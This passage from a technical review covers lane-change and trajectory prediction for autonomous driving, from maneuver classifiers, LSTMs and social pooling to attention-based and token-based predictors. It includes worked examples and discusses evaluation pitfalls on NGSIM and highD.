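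The random forest, which combines the votes of 128 decision trees, performed best. Wirthmüller and colleagues measured each classifier by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For left lane changes, this is the probability that the classifier scores a random moment before such a change higher than a random other moment. The forest reached 0.978 for lane changes up to 5 s ahead, compared with 0.976 for a small neural network and 0.943 for a naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes treats all inputs as independent once the maneuver is known, which is clearly wrong for inputs such as a car's distance from the line and its sideways speed.

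Wirthmüller and colleagues then set the forest's threshold so that it wrongly reported a left lane change in fewer than 1% of moments without one. On average, the forest first detected a left lane change 3.8 s before the vehicle's center crossed the line, and its prediction stayed the same from 3.1 s before the crossing. Left lane changes were easier to predict than right ones. Wirthmüller and colleagues suggest this is because drivers often move left to overtake a slower vehicle, a reason other road users can observe, but move right to leave the highway. The car behind the truck is therefore one of the easier cases to predict.

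The neural network did about as well with 24 selected inputs as with the full set. Inputs such as fog lamps, tunnels or the distance to the next exit had almost no effect on average, though they may still matter in situations too rare to affect the average. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) argues for modeling how physical signals develop before a lane change, and not only their current values. For example, knowing that a car is 30 cm off the center of its lane is not enough to tell whether it is moving toward the line or returning from it.

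### From a maneuver to a trajectory

Lane following made up about 94% of the data in Wirthmüller and colleagues' study, so they trained their classifiers on equal numbers of each maneuver to keep them from ignoring lane changes. But in the highway example, a classifier trained on as many lane changes as lane keepings would give the drift a lane-change probability of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.14) = 0.79. Multiplying 0.79 by the true lane-change prior of 0.10 and 0.21 by the lane-keeping prior of 0.90, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, brings the lane-change probability back to 0.30.

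Wirthmüller and colleagues measured how much this correction matters in a mixture of experts. Each expert is a mixture of Gaussians trained on one maneuver, and the classifier's probabilities are the experts' weights. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of the vehicle's actual sideways position for different weights from the neural network and, for comparison, for a model without maneuver classes.

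| Method | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Only the expert for the likeliest maneuver | 8.79 |
| All experts, uncorrected probabilities | 7.90 |
| One model without maneuver classes | 7.76 |
| All experts, corrected probabilities | 7.61 |
| Expert for the true maneuver | 7.55 |

With uncorrected probabilities, the two-step method did worse than a single model with no maneuver classes, so a classifier that ranks cases well can still make a forecast worse. Using only the most likely maneuver was the worst choice. When the classifier is wrong, the whole forecast comes from an expert trained on a different maneuver, and the predicted position can jump from one moment to the next. The standard remedy for these classification errors is to weight all the experts. Wirthmüller and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the maneuver probabilities as inputs and learns how much to rely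 on them. With the random forest, this model did slightly better than correcting the probabilities by hand.

For the position along the road, however, the model without maneuver classes was slightly better than any of the combinations, although Wirthmüller and colleagues had expected drivers to accelerate when they move left. Even when the maneuver is known, the sideways position remains hard to predict. After 5 s, the median sideways error was 0.19 m for vehicles that followed their lane but 1.25 m for left lane changes and 1.80 m for right ones, mainly because the classifier does not specify when the maneuver will end. The overall median of 0.21 m mostly reflects vehicles that stayed in their lane.

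A Gaussian process is another way to model the trajectory. It is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the positions at any set of times follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Suppose drivers deviate from a typical lane-change path with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and two deviations t seconds apart have a correlation of exp(−t²/2). If the ego vehicle has just measured the car's position exactly, the standard deviation t seconds later is

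σ(t) = 0.5 · √(1 − exp(−t²)) meters,

which is 0.24 m after half a second and 0.50 m after two seconds. By then the measurement hardly helps, and the forecast depends on how drivers typically change lanes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *A Probabilistic Architecture of Long-Term Vehicle Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, combine a Gaussian process with a dynamic Bayesian network, which links the variables across time steps. The network infers the driver's intention from traffic rules and the vehicle's motion. The Gaussian process then predicts the path, taking into account a short-term forecast from a model of the vehicle. They tested the system only on lane changes, so the results do not show how often it would predict one for a car that stays in its lane.

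### How much data the method needs

Maneuver classes can let a predictor work with few training examples. Augustin, Hofmann and Konigorski (2019), in *Prediction of Highway Lane Changes Based on Prototype Trajectories*, had only 434 lane changes and used 70% of them for training. They grouped similar lane changes by sideways motion alone, so that fast and slow vehicles could share a group, and averaged each group into a prototype path, which gave six prototypes for each direction. Their program compares a vehicle's latest motion with every prototype. A set of 90 small decision trees then estimates the maneuver from the closest matches and the vehicle's sideways position and speed.

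An earlier version of the program predicted the path from the single best-matching prototype, but it was often wrong at medium horizons because many lane changes look alike at first. Augustin and colleagues therefore averaged the prototypes, giving closer matches more weight, and the mean sideways error then stayed near 0.3 m for predictions 2 to 4 s ahead. This figure covers only predictions made after the program had correctly recognized the lane change, so it excludes lane changes the program missed.

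The program recognized 89% of the data points belonging to left lane changes, with a precision of 96%. But Augustin and colleagues calculated precision as if left lane changes were as common as all other driving. If only 3% of data points belonged to left lane changes, the same error rates would mean that only a little over 40% of the program's left lane-change predictions were correct.

### When a lane change begins

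Augustin and colleagues' program recognized lane changes an average of 1.7 s in advance, compared with 3.8 s for left lane changes in Wirthmüller and colleagues' study. Much of this gap comes from how the two teams label the start of a lane change. Augustin and colleagues start it when the car's sideways speed exceeds 0.2 m/s, so even a perfect program would have recognized their lane changes only about 2 s in advance. Wirthmüller and colleagues start it 5 s before the car crosses into the next lane. Their program can also use the surrounding traffic, whereas Augustin and colleagues use only the car's own motion, which shows no sign of a lane change until the maneuver is under way.

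Any speed threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If a car's sideways speed increases by 0.1 m/s every second, the car takes two seconds to reach a threshold of 0.2 m/s, and its motion until then is labeled as lane keeping. The model therefore learns to classify the start of a slow lane change as lane keeping.

Defining the classes by what happens within a fixed time avoids having to choose when a maneuver starts. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025), which compares several neural networks on highD, labels a track as a lane change if the car changes lanes within a set maximum time. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* (2025) does the same with data that include traffic in Hong Kong. But the choice of time limit also affects the classes. A car that crosses the line in four seconds is in the lane-change class if the limit is five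 seconds, but in the lane-keeping class if it is three. Under Wirthmüller and colleagues' rule, recognizing a lane change 5.1 s in advance counts as an error.

The 0.30 in the highway example likewise means a 30% chance of a lane change within five seconds. The chance within two seconds would be lower, and a planner that used one in place of the other would brake too early or too late. Kılınç and colleagues make the time limit explicit by estimating separate probabilities for limits of one to six seconds.

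Some behavior remains hard to classify even with a clear time limit. A driver may start to pull out, notice the ego vehicle and move back, which is neither an ordinary lane change nor ordinary lane keeping. Adding classes can capture more of these cases, but each class then has fewer training examples, and results based on different sets of classes are hard to compare.

Maneuver classes also make it difficult to predict several vehicles together, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. With three maneuvers each, the car and the truck have nine combinations, while ten vehicles have 59,049. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention and Trajectory* (2026) notes that most lane-change prediction still focuses on one target vehicle, using the surrounding vehicles as context but generally not estimating their future maneuvers. Deo and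 Trivedi's recurrent network keeps a short list of maneuvers for the target vehicle but learns from examples how the surrounding vehicles affect its motion.

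## Recurrent networks and social pooling

A recurrent network reads a track one position at a time. After each position it updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the track so far. In the simplest version the new state is

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + R·hₜ₋₁ + b),

where xₜ is the latest position, hₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Training sets the weights W and R and the offsets b. They stay the same at every step, so one network can read tracks of any length.

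### The LSTM cell

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error, and the influence of an early position shrinks or grows by some factor at every later step. If the factor is 0.7 and the track has five positions per second, a position from three seconds ago has 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%, of its original influence, and the network learns almost nothing from it.

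Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997 mainly to solve this problem, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). Their network has a separate memory cell that carries its value over from step to step with a fixed weight of one, so the training signal can cross many steps without fading. Later researchers added a forget gate, which lets the network clear the cell. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, set out the standard equations. Without the optional links from the cell to the gates, they are:

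| Part | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W_f·xₜ + R_f·hₜ₋₁ + b_f) | Share of the old memory to keep |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W_i·xₜ + R_i·hₜ₋₁ + b_i) | Share of the new content to store |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W_o·xₜ + R_o·hₜ₋₁ + b_o) | Share of the memory to pass on |
| New content | gₜ = tanh(W_g·xₜ + R_g·hₜ₋₁ + b_g) | Candidate for storage |
| Memory cell | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ | Updated memory |
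| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | Output of this step |

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Suppose one element of the memory represents a car's drift to the left and has the value 0.40. If the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content 0.2, the element becomes 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.46. With an output gate of 0.8, the network passes on 0.8 × tanh(0.46) ≈ 0.34. In practice, training, rather than the developers, determines what each element stores, and it is often hard to say what that is.

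Greff's team compared the standard LSTM cell with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. None of the variants was significantly better, and the forget gate and the tanh at the output mattered most. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular simplification, merges the input and forget gates into one.

### From a past track to a future one

Most recurrent predictors use two LSTMs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the vehicle's past track, and its last hidden state summarizes the vehicle's motion. The decoder starts from that summary and generates the future track one step at a time. In Deo and Trivedi's model, the encoder compresses 3 s of history, sampled at five positions per second, into a state of 64 numbers, from which the decoder generates 25 future steps.

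At each of these steps, the decoder outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian defined by five numbers: a mean and a standard deviation in each direction, and a correlation that tilts the distribution's elliptical contours. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded positions, so the network learns both where the vehicle is likely to go and how large its forecast errors tend to be.

*An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2018) applied LSTMs to all the vehicles on one of NGSIM's two highways, whereas many earlier studies had used handpicked tracks. The network's typical sideways error was about 0.7 m for predictions ten seconds ahead. However, this average mostly reflects vehicles staying in their lanes, and the network responded to changes with a delay.

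### What a single track leaves out

In the highway scene, the car has driven at a steady 25 m/s for the last three seconds, and its track would be the same without the slow truck ahead. A network that receives only this track therefore makes the same forecast with or without the truck. The best it can learn is the average behavior of all cars that have been driving steadily, most of which have no slow truck in front of them.

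On NGSIM, a plain LSTM of this kind is only slightly better than constant velocity. In *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) retrained Deo and Trivedi's plain LSTM and fitted their own constant-velocity Kalman filter. At 5 s ahead, the LSTM had an RMSE of 6.26 m and the filter 6.70 m. Each missed the true position by more than 2 m in 71% of cases.

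### Social pooling

*Social LSTM* (Alahi, Goel and colleagues, 2016) makes each pedestrian's forecast depend on the people nearby. Pedestrians in crowds step aside for one another in ways that can't be seen in any one person's track. Each person gets an LSTM with the same weights. The number of neighbors varies, which is a problem because a network needs an input of fixed size.

Their solution is a grid with the person at its center. In each cell, the program adds up the hidden states of the neighbors who stand there:

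Hᵢ(m, n) = Σ hⱼ, summed over all neighbors j of person i in cell (m, n).

The grid stays the same size however many neighbors it holds, and it roughly preserves their positions. Another layer compresses the grid into a short list of numbers, which enters person i's LSTM together with that person's own position. The program repeats this at every time step. Once the observations end, it fills the grids using its own predicted positions, so a predicted turn by one person can change the forecast for the others at the next step.

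Alahi and colleagues observed each person for 3.2 s and predicted the next 4.8 s. They trained on four sets of recordings and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Social pooling reduced the average error from 0.44 for separate LSTMs to 0.27. A simpler version that used only the neighbors' positions, without their hidden states, reached 0.28, so most of the gain came from position. In the university set, where the crowd was dense, adding the hidden states reduced the error from 0.35 to 0.27. Motion probably matters more on a highway. A truck 30 m ahead is a reason to change lanes if it drives at 20 m/s, but not if it drives at 25 m/s.

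Giving the model information about neighbors does not guarantee that its predicted paths avoid them. The training loss penalizes distance from the recorded path but has no separate penalty for collisions. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025), which extends the method, notes that Social LSTM occasionally predicts paths on which pedestrians collide.

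### Convolutional social pooling

Deo and Trivedi adapted the idea to highways. One encoder with shared weights reads the last three seconds of each vehicle's track. The model then places the neighbors' final encoder states in a grid of 13 rows and 3 columns around the target vehicle. The columns are the target's lane and the lanes on either side, and each row covers 15 feet (4.6 m), about one car length. In the highway scene, the ego vehicle starts just out of range behind the car. Half a second later it is 27 m behind it, and its encoder state appears in the last row of the left column.

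With 64 numbers per cell, the full grid holds 13 × 3 × 64 = 2,496 numbers, most of them zero. The earlier version of social pooling processes them with a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every cell and therefore handles neighbors in new positions poorly. Suppose the training data include vehicles four and six rows back in the left lane, but never five. The weights for that cell always multiply zeros, so training never fits them to the data. If the ego vehicle occupies that cell in a test, the forecast processes its state with weights that are still close to random.

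A convolutional layer instead applies one small filter with the same weights at every position in the grid, so what it learns from vehicles in the fourth and sixth rows also applies to the fifth. A filter that covers 3 by 3 cells, for example, has 9 × 64 = 576 weights for each output. A max-pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small group of cells, so moving a vehicle by one row often changes the result little. Deo and Trivedi join this summary of the traffic to a summary of the target's own motion and pass both to the decoder.

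They tested the argument by removing every training example with a vehicle in an odd-numbered cell of the target's lane, and every test example with one in an even-numbered cell. No test arrangement had therefore appeared in training, although very similar ones had. The fully connected version became almost as inaccurate as the plain LSTM, while the convolutional version lost less accuracy. Real data rarely have such regular gaps, so this experiment shows the advantage of convolution at its largest.

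### Six maneuvers and one recorded outcome

Like the maneuver-based predictors described earlier, the complete model computes a probability and a trajectory distribution for each maneuver. The six maneuvers combine three lateral classes (keeping the lane, changing left and changing right) with two longitudinal ones (normal driving and braking). For each maneuver, the decoder receives the same description of the traffic plus a marker for that maneuver, and generates a Gaussian for each future time step.

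The class boundaries are rough. A vehicle counts as changing lanes from 4 s before it crosses the line until 4 s after. If the car in the highway scene will cross in 4.5 s, it is labeled as lane keeping, even though the 5 s forecast should end in the left lane. A vehicle counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 s is less than 0.8 times its current speed. A car that slows from 25 m/s to the truck's 20 m/s never meets this condition. Even the car that brakes at a steady 2 m/s² narrowly misses it, because its average speed is exactly 20 m/s, not below it.

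The network estimates the probabilities of sideways and lengthwise maneuvers separately and multiplies them, which treats the two choices as independent. Suppose 30% of drivers in the car's position pull out and never brake, while half of the other 70% brake. Then 35% of all drivers brake, and the model assigns a probability of 0.30 × 0.35, or about 10%, to pulling out while braking, although no driver does both.

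Training faces the problem that each recording shows only one outcome. If the driver stayed behind the truck, nobody knows what path a lane change would have taken. Deo and Trivedi therefore train the network only on the maneuver k that occurred, by minimizing

−ln P(k | X) − ln p(Y | k, X),

where X stands for the observed tracks and Y for the recorded future. The first term improves the maneuver probabilities and the second improves the trajectory for that maneuver. They could have used the likelihood of the whole mixture, which is what the test measures. But the network would then get credit for matching a left lane change with any of its six trajectories, and the trajectory with that name might end up describing something else.

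### The 2018 results

Deo and Trivedi tested on NGSIM. The table gives their RMSE in meters and the negative log-likelihood (NLL); lower is better for both.

| Model | RMSE at 1 s | RMSE at 3 s | RMSE at 5 s | NLL at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| Plain LSTM | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| Social pooling | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| Convolutional pooling | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
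| Convolutional pooling with maneuvers | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

Including neighboring vehicles reduced the prediction error at 5 s by 1.72 m, and convolution reduced it by another 0.18 m. At 1 s, the models' errors are nearly equal because a car has little time to react to the vehicles around it.

Adding maneuvers made the RMSE slightly worse but gave the best NLL. The RMSE is computed from only the most probable maneuver. As in the earlier example of a car that may pass a truck on either side, a model that averages the outcomes therefore gets a better RMSE, while one that gives each real outcome its own probability gets a better NLL.

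The published likelihoods should be interpreted with caution. Mercat and colleagues reproduced the constant-velocity RMSE almost exactly, but their NLL was 4.44 rather than 7.76. They suspect that Deo and Trivedi calculated it differently, perhaps in feet. A change of unit would shift every NLL by the same amount, but in Mercat and colleagues' recalculation the constant-velocity value fell by 3.32 and the plain LSTM's by only 1.20, from 4.99 to 3.79. The constant-velocity filter in the 2018 table may also have estimated uncertainty badly. Comparisons among the LSTM versions are safer because these models share the same form of output.

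Mercat's group also questioned the choice of maneuvers, replacing the six maneuvers with six constant-velocity forecasts, all straight ahead at slightly different speeds. At 5 s, all six forecasts were more than 2 m off in 30% of cases, compared with 44% for the maneuver model. They call this a strong argument against using hand-defined maneuvers as modes. The criticism is fair for NGSIM, where speed varies much more than lane position and the maneuver model has only two longitudinal classes. But none of the six forecasts would have the car behind the truck change lanes. Their probabilities were also poor, with an NLL of 5.39, worse than the 4.44 of a single constant-velocity forecast.

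### No map, a short grid and a familiar road

The model receives only vehicle tracks, which Deo and Trivedi name as a limitation. An empty left column in the grid can mean that the left lane is free or that there is no left lane. The network has no other input to distinguish the two cases, so it may predict a lane change into the median barrier. It also cannot predict that a driver will move over because a lane is about to end.

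The grid's 27 m range at first leaves out the ego vehicle, and it is also too short to include the truck ahead early enough. If the truck is 15 m long and the program measures from front bumper to front bumper, the truck enters the grid only when the car is 12 m behind it. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, that is about 2.5 s before contact. By then, most drivers would already have braked or pulled out. Developers can enlarge the grid, but distance is an imperfect guide to relevance. In one scene examined in *CRAT-Pred* (2022), choosing neighbors by distance left out a vehicle that was about to follow the same path as the target.

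The test vehicles also came from the same roads and recordings as the training vehicles, so the network may already have been trained on the slowdown it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how much this lowered the 2018 errors.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much familiar places can raise test scores, although it covers a different kind of system, networks that turn sensor data directly into a driving plan. In the standard benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. The researchers trained each network once on the original data and once on data from separate areas, then compared both versions on scenes that neither had trained on. The networks with cameras lost 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100 when they could no longer rely on familiar places. A simple network that received only the ego vehicle's state and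 past motion lost 1.5 points. Deo and Trivedi's inputs are closer to those of the simple network, since their coordinates do not reveal where on the highway a vehicle is. Memorized places are therefore probably a smaller problem for their model, but the comparison does not cover training and test vehicles that share a traffic jam.

Newer highway studies separate training and test data more carefully. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* keeps all windows from one vehicle's trajectory in the same split. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* divides highD by recording location, training on four sites and testing on two others. This also tests whether a model works on roads absent from its training data, as it must in a production vehicle.

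### Later ways of pooling

The exact method of pooling has turned out to matter less than the 2018 results suggested. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Hasan, Solernou and colleagues, 2021) compared three methods in the same model on the same NGSIM data. At 5 s, the RMSE was 3.83 m for the original social pooling, 3.87 m for convolutional pooling, and 3.84 m for the method from Social GAN, a pedestrian predictor. The Social GAN method needs no grid. A small network processes each neighbor's hidden state and its position relative to the target, and the model keeps the largest value of each output across all neighbors. Convolution may have lost its advantage because few grid cells remain empty when there is enough varied training data.

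The differences were larger when the results were separated by maneuver. With convolutional pooling, the error at 5 s was 3.72 m for vehicles that kept their lane, 5.88 m for left lane changes and 7.76 m for right ones. Hasan and colleagues then described positions by distance and angle instead of lengthwise and sideways coordinates, which reduced the error for right lane changes to 7.32 m. Adding the speed at which vehicles approach or move apart reduced it further, to 6.74 m. Neither change made much difference for vehicles that kept their lane. Better inputs therefore helped more than a new pooling layer, mostly in rare cases that have little effect on the overall average.

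*SocialTraj* (2025) describes two other variants that change what the grid contains or how far it reaches. PiP adds the ego vehicle's planned trajectory to convolutional pooling. This suits the highway scene, where the car's driver is more likely to pull out if the ego vehicle is about to slow down. WSiP combines nearby and distant interactions using a method based on how waves add up.

*Multi-Head Attention for Multi-Modal Joint Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2019) describes another line of work, which first added attention to the grid and then removed the grid. Attention computes a weight for each neighboring vehicle from the traffic, so a distant truck can have more influence than a car alongside. These models still used LSTMs to process the vehicle tracks.

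### Recurrent predictors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build recurrent predictors for highways. *X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025) uses an extended LSTM with a more flexible memory as its encoder, an ordinary LSTM as its decoder, and attention between vehicles. The decoder predicts the car's acceleration and turn rate within physical limits, and a simple motion model converts these into a path, so the forecast cannot jump sideways.

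On highD, Chugh and colleagues' model had an RMSE of 2.16 m at 5 s, compared with 6.52 m for convolutional social pooling trained on the same data. The new memory contributed little to this improvement. When they used ordinary LSTMs for both parts, the mean error at 5 s rose only from 1.76 to 1.85 m. Without the motion model, the error was 2.65 m, although that version also used different inputs. On NGSIM, the motion model slightly increased the error at 5 s, probably because NGSIM's recorded accelerations are often physically impossible.

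Convolutional social pooling had an RMSE of 7.66 m at 5 s on NGSIM in these tests, up from 4.37 m in 2018. The choice of data is probably the main reason. Chugh's team used equal numbers of lane keepings, left changes and right changes, as *Prediction and Interpretation of Vehicle Trajectories in the Graph Spectral Domain* (2023) had done. Combining with equal weight the errors that Hasan's group found for convolutional pooling on the three maneuvers gives an RMSE of about 6.0 m, so the mix of maneuvers alone could explain more than half of the increase. The balanced training set also had only 1,634 examples.

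Elsewhere, the 2016 and 2018 models mostly serve as baselines. *STRAP* (2025) compares a predictor that gives more weight to risky neighbors with constant velocity, social pooling and convolutional pooling on NGSIM and highD. *SocialTraj* uses both pooling models, PiP and WSiP as baselines. Plain LSTMs remain useful for controlled experiments, such as Gadzhiev and Morochko's 2026 tests of sampling rates.

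*Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still follows Deo and Trivedi's scoring method and reports an average RMSE of 1.67 m and an average NLL of 3.66 on NGSIM. Deo and Trivedi's maneuver model averages 2.35 m and 2.73 over their five horizons. The newer model's higher NLL is more likely due to differences in the data or in how the two papers calculate NLL than to much worse uncertainty estimates. Even the RMSE of convolutional pooling at 5 s on NGSIM ranges from 3.87 to 7.66 m across these studies, so a new model can be meaningfully compared with it only if both used the same training and test data.

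## Attention-based predictors and the models now in use

Deo and Trivedi's grid leaves out lanes and any vehicle more than 27 m ahead or behind. Newer predictors take in the lanes, traffic lights and vehicles in a much larger area, and training determines how strongly each affects the forecast. They combine these inputs using attention, the operation at the core of large language models.

### Roads and tracks as sets of vectors

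Many earlier networks that used detailed maps took the scene as a color image seen from above and processed it with convolutional layers. In *VectorNet*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) built such a network as a baseline. For data from Argoverse, the forerunner of Argoverse 2, its input was a stack of 20 images, one per past time step. Each pixel covered about 33 cm, so a car that drifted 30 cm toward the lane line would move less than one pixel.

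Their own model replaces the images with short arrows. Each arrow has a start point, an end point, attributes such as a speed limit or a time, and the number of the line it belongs to. A lane boundary becomes a chain of arrows of equal length, and a track becomes a chain with one arrow per 0.1 s. A small network processes the arrows and merges each chain into one list of numbers, and attention then relates the chains to one another. It performed as well as or better than the image version, with over 70% fewer parameters and roughly a tenth of the computation.

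VectorNet centers all coordinates on the target vehicle, so it has to process the scene again for each new target. Later models such as QCNet (2023) instead describe each pair of elements by their distance, direction and difference in heading. In the highway scene, the ego vehicle has the same heading as the car and is almost directly behind it, slightly to the left, with 29.7 m between their front bumpers. These values would be the same anywhere on the highway, so the model can process each element once and reuse the result for every target.

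### How attention weighs the neighbors

For every element of the scene, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), which describes a predictor called ModeSeq, gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) · V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and D is the length of each query and key. For one target vehicle with query q, the weight of neighbor j is

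wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √D) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ / √D), summed over all neighbors i,

and the output is the sum of the neighbors' values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by √D keeps long lists from producing such large products that one neighbor gets nearly all the weight.

In this example, the target is the car behind the truck, and D = 4. The scene now includes a third neighbor, a car far ahead in the left lane that is pulling away. Each value here is a single number, positive if the neighbor is a reason to change lanes and negative if it is a reason to wait.

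| Neighbor | q·k | q·k / √D | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck at 20 m/s | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Ego vehicle | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | −0.8 |
| Distant car | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The output is 0.67 × 1.0 − 0.24 × 0.8 = 0.47, which favors a lane change. If the truck drove at 25 m/s, its key and value would be different. If its product and value both fell to 0, the weights would become 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output would become −0.46. The truck's position is the same in both cases, so the network has learned to treat it differently because of its speed.

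Real networks use longer lists, for example 128 numbers, and apply several sets of weights in parallel. They also have to limit the number of pairs. A Waymo model from 2025 describes each scene with 673 elements, which form about 450,000 pairs. To reduce the number of pairs, QCNet computes attention separately over each vehicle's past, between vehicles and the map, and among vehicles.

### From fixed anchors to learned queries

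A predictor also has to turn this description of the scene into several possible futures. MultiPath starts from a set of typical trajectories, called anchors, that are fixed before training, and adjusts them to the scene. Its successor, MultiPath++, learns the anchors during training.

Other models start from learned queries, one for each possible future. Each query is a list of numbers adjusted during training, and the model uses it, through attention, to gather information from the scene. QCNet (Zhou et al., 2023, *Query Centric Trajectory Prediction*) combines learned queries with anchors. The queries first produce rough trajectories, which a second stage then uses as anchors and corrects.

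Because each recording shows only one outcome, most of these models use winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one. In the earlier example of drivers who pass a truck on either side, one predicted trajectory moves toward the left path and another toward the right, so neither ends up in the middle.

A drawback of predicting many trajectories is that several may represent the same maneuver. Wayformer and MTR, two widely used predictors, produce 64 trajectories per vehicle and then reduce them to about six. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that winner-take-all training tends to split a common maneuver across many trajectories. Suppose a car has a 70% chance of staying in its lane and a 30% chance of moving left. If 56 trajectories divide the first probability equally and 8 divide the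 second, each lane-keeping trajectory gets 1.25% and each lane change gets 3.75%. The six most probable trajectories are then all lane changes, so a forecast that keeps only those six leaves out the more likely maneuver.

MTR handles the surplus by keeping the most probable trajectory and discarding others close to it. In this example, that would leave one trajectory for each maneuver, with probabilities of 3.75% and 1.25%, so the less likely maneuver would get the higher probability. Wayformer merges nearby trajectories, and if it adds their probabilities, it recovers the 30% and 70%. Wu and colleagues found that merging trajectories, weighted by their probabilities, reduced distance errors in several existing models without retraining.

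ModeSeq avoids much of the duplication by generating its futures one at a time, each depending on those before it. With only three futures per vehicle, it scored as well on Waymo's main accuracy measure as QCNet did with six. This could matter in production, where many planners use no more than three, according to *Mode-as-Sequence*.

### Sampling and motion tokens

A model can also sample possible futures at random. Latent-variable models draw a short random code and convert it into a trajectory. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Flow matching, which *TrajFlow* (2025) applies to Waymo's data, also turns noise into trajectories but needs only a few steps.

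Sampling puts no fixed limit on the number of futures, but it can miss rare ones. If the car has a 1% chance of changing lanes, 64 independent samples have only a 47% chance of including a lane change. With 1,024 samples, the model would almost certainly produce one, but sampling would take 16 times as much computation.

MotionLM builds each trajectory from motion tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence from words. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a later Waymo model of this kind. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, draws one and uses it as input for the next step. Each token specifies how much the displacement changes from the previous step. At two steps per second, a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 12.5 m per step. If it brakes at 2 m/s², each step is 0.5 m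 shorter than the last, so repeating one token describes steady braking.

Small errors can build up over such a sequence. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) uses longer pieces of 1.5 s, so a six-second forecast takes only four steps. It describes each piece with 24 continuous numbers instead of a token from a list. Xu et al. note that errors can still accumulate, particularly in rare or sharp maneuvers.

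### Predicting several vehicles together

The simplest way to get joint futures is to predict each vehicle separately and combine the results. If each vehicle has six predicted futures, two vehicles have 36 combinations and eight have about 1.7 million. Many of these combinations also make no sense, such as two cars moving into the same gap.

*JAM* (2025) uses separate predictions only as a first stage, which sorts its queries by type of trajectory so that the proposals include rare maneuvers. A second network takes these proposals and the scene as input and learns which combinations are likely.

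ModeSeq's joint version directly predicts six futures of the whole scene, each with one trajectory per vehicle. Attention among the vehicles within a future makes their trajectories consistent with one another. Each future gets a single score, which is used to rank it. Six futures keep the output small but may be too few. If three pairs of vehicles in different parts of a scene each have two likely outcomes, there are already eight combinations.

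During training, a program can select the forecast closest to the recorded outcome for each vehicle separately or for the whole scene. In two example scenes from *IMR* (2026), selecting by vehicle gave varied but less accurate forecasts, while selecting by scene produced none that matched the recorded outcome. Combining the two rules improved the joint version of brier-minFDE on Argoverse 2 by 0.06 compared with QCNeXt, the previous best model.

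Token models need no list of combinations. Baniodeh and colleagues' model predicts eight road users at once with

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Π Π p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S), multiplied over all steps t and road users m.

Here aₜᵐ is the token of road user m at step t, Aₜ contains all the tokens of that step, and S is the observed scene. Within a step, the model draws each token independently. Two cars beside the same gap may therefore both start moving into it, but half a second later each car's token depends on what the other has just done. If drivers in the training data usually back off at that point, few of the sampled futures end with both cars in the gap.

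Joint forecasts are much harder to get right. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* test, a model predicts up to six joint futures for two road users. The forecast counts as a hit only if one of these futures is close to what both road users actually did. The joint version of ModeSeq missed in 28% of vehicle cases, compared with 11% for the version that predicts vehicles separately. Part of the difference arises because the joint test uses scenes selected for their interactions.

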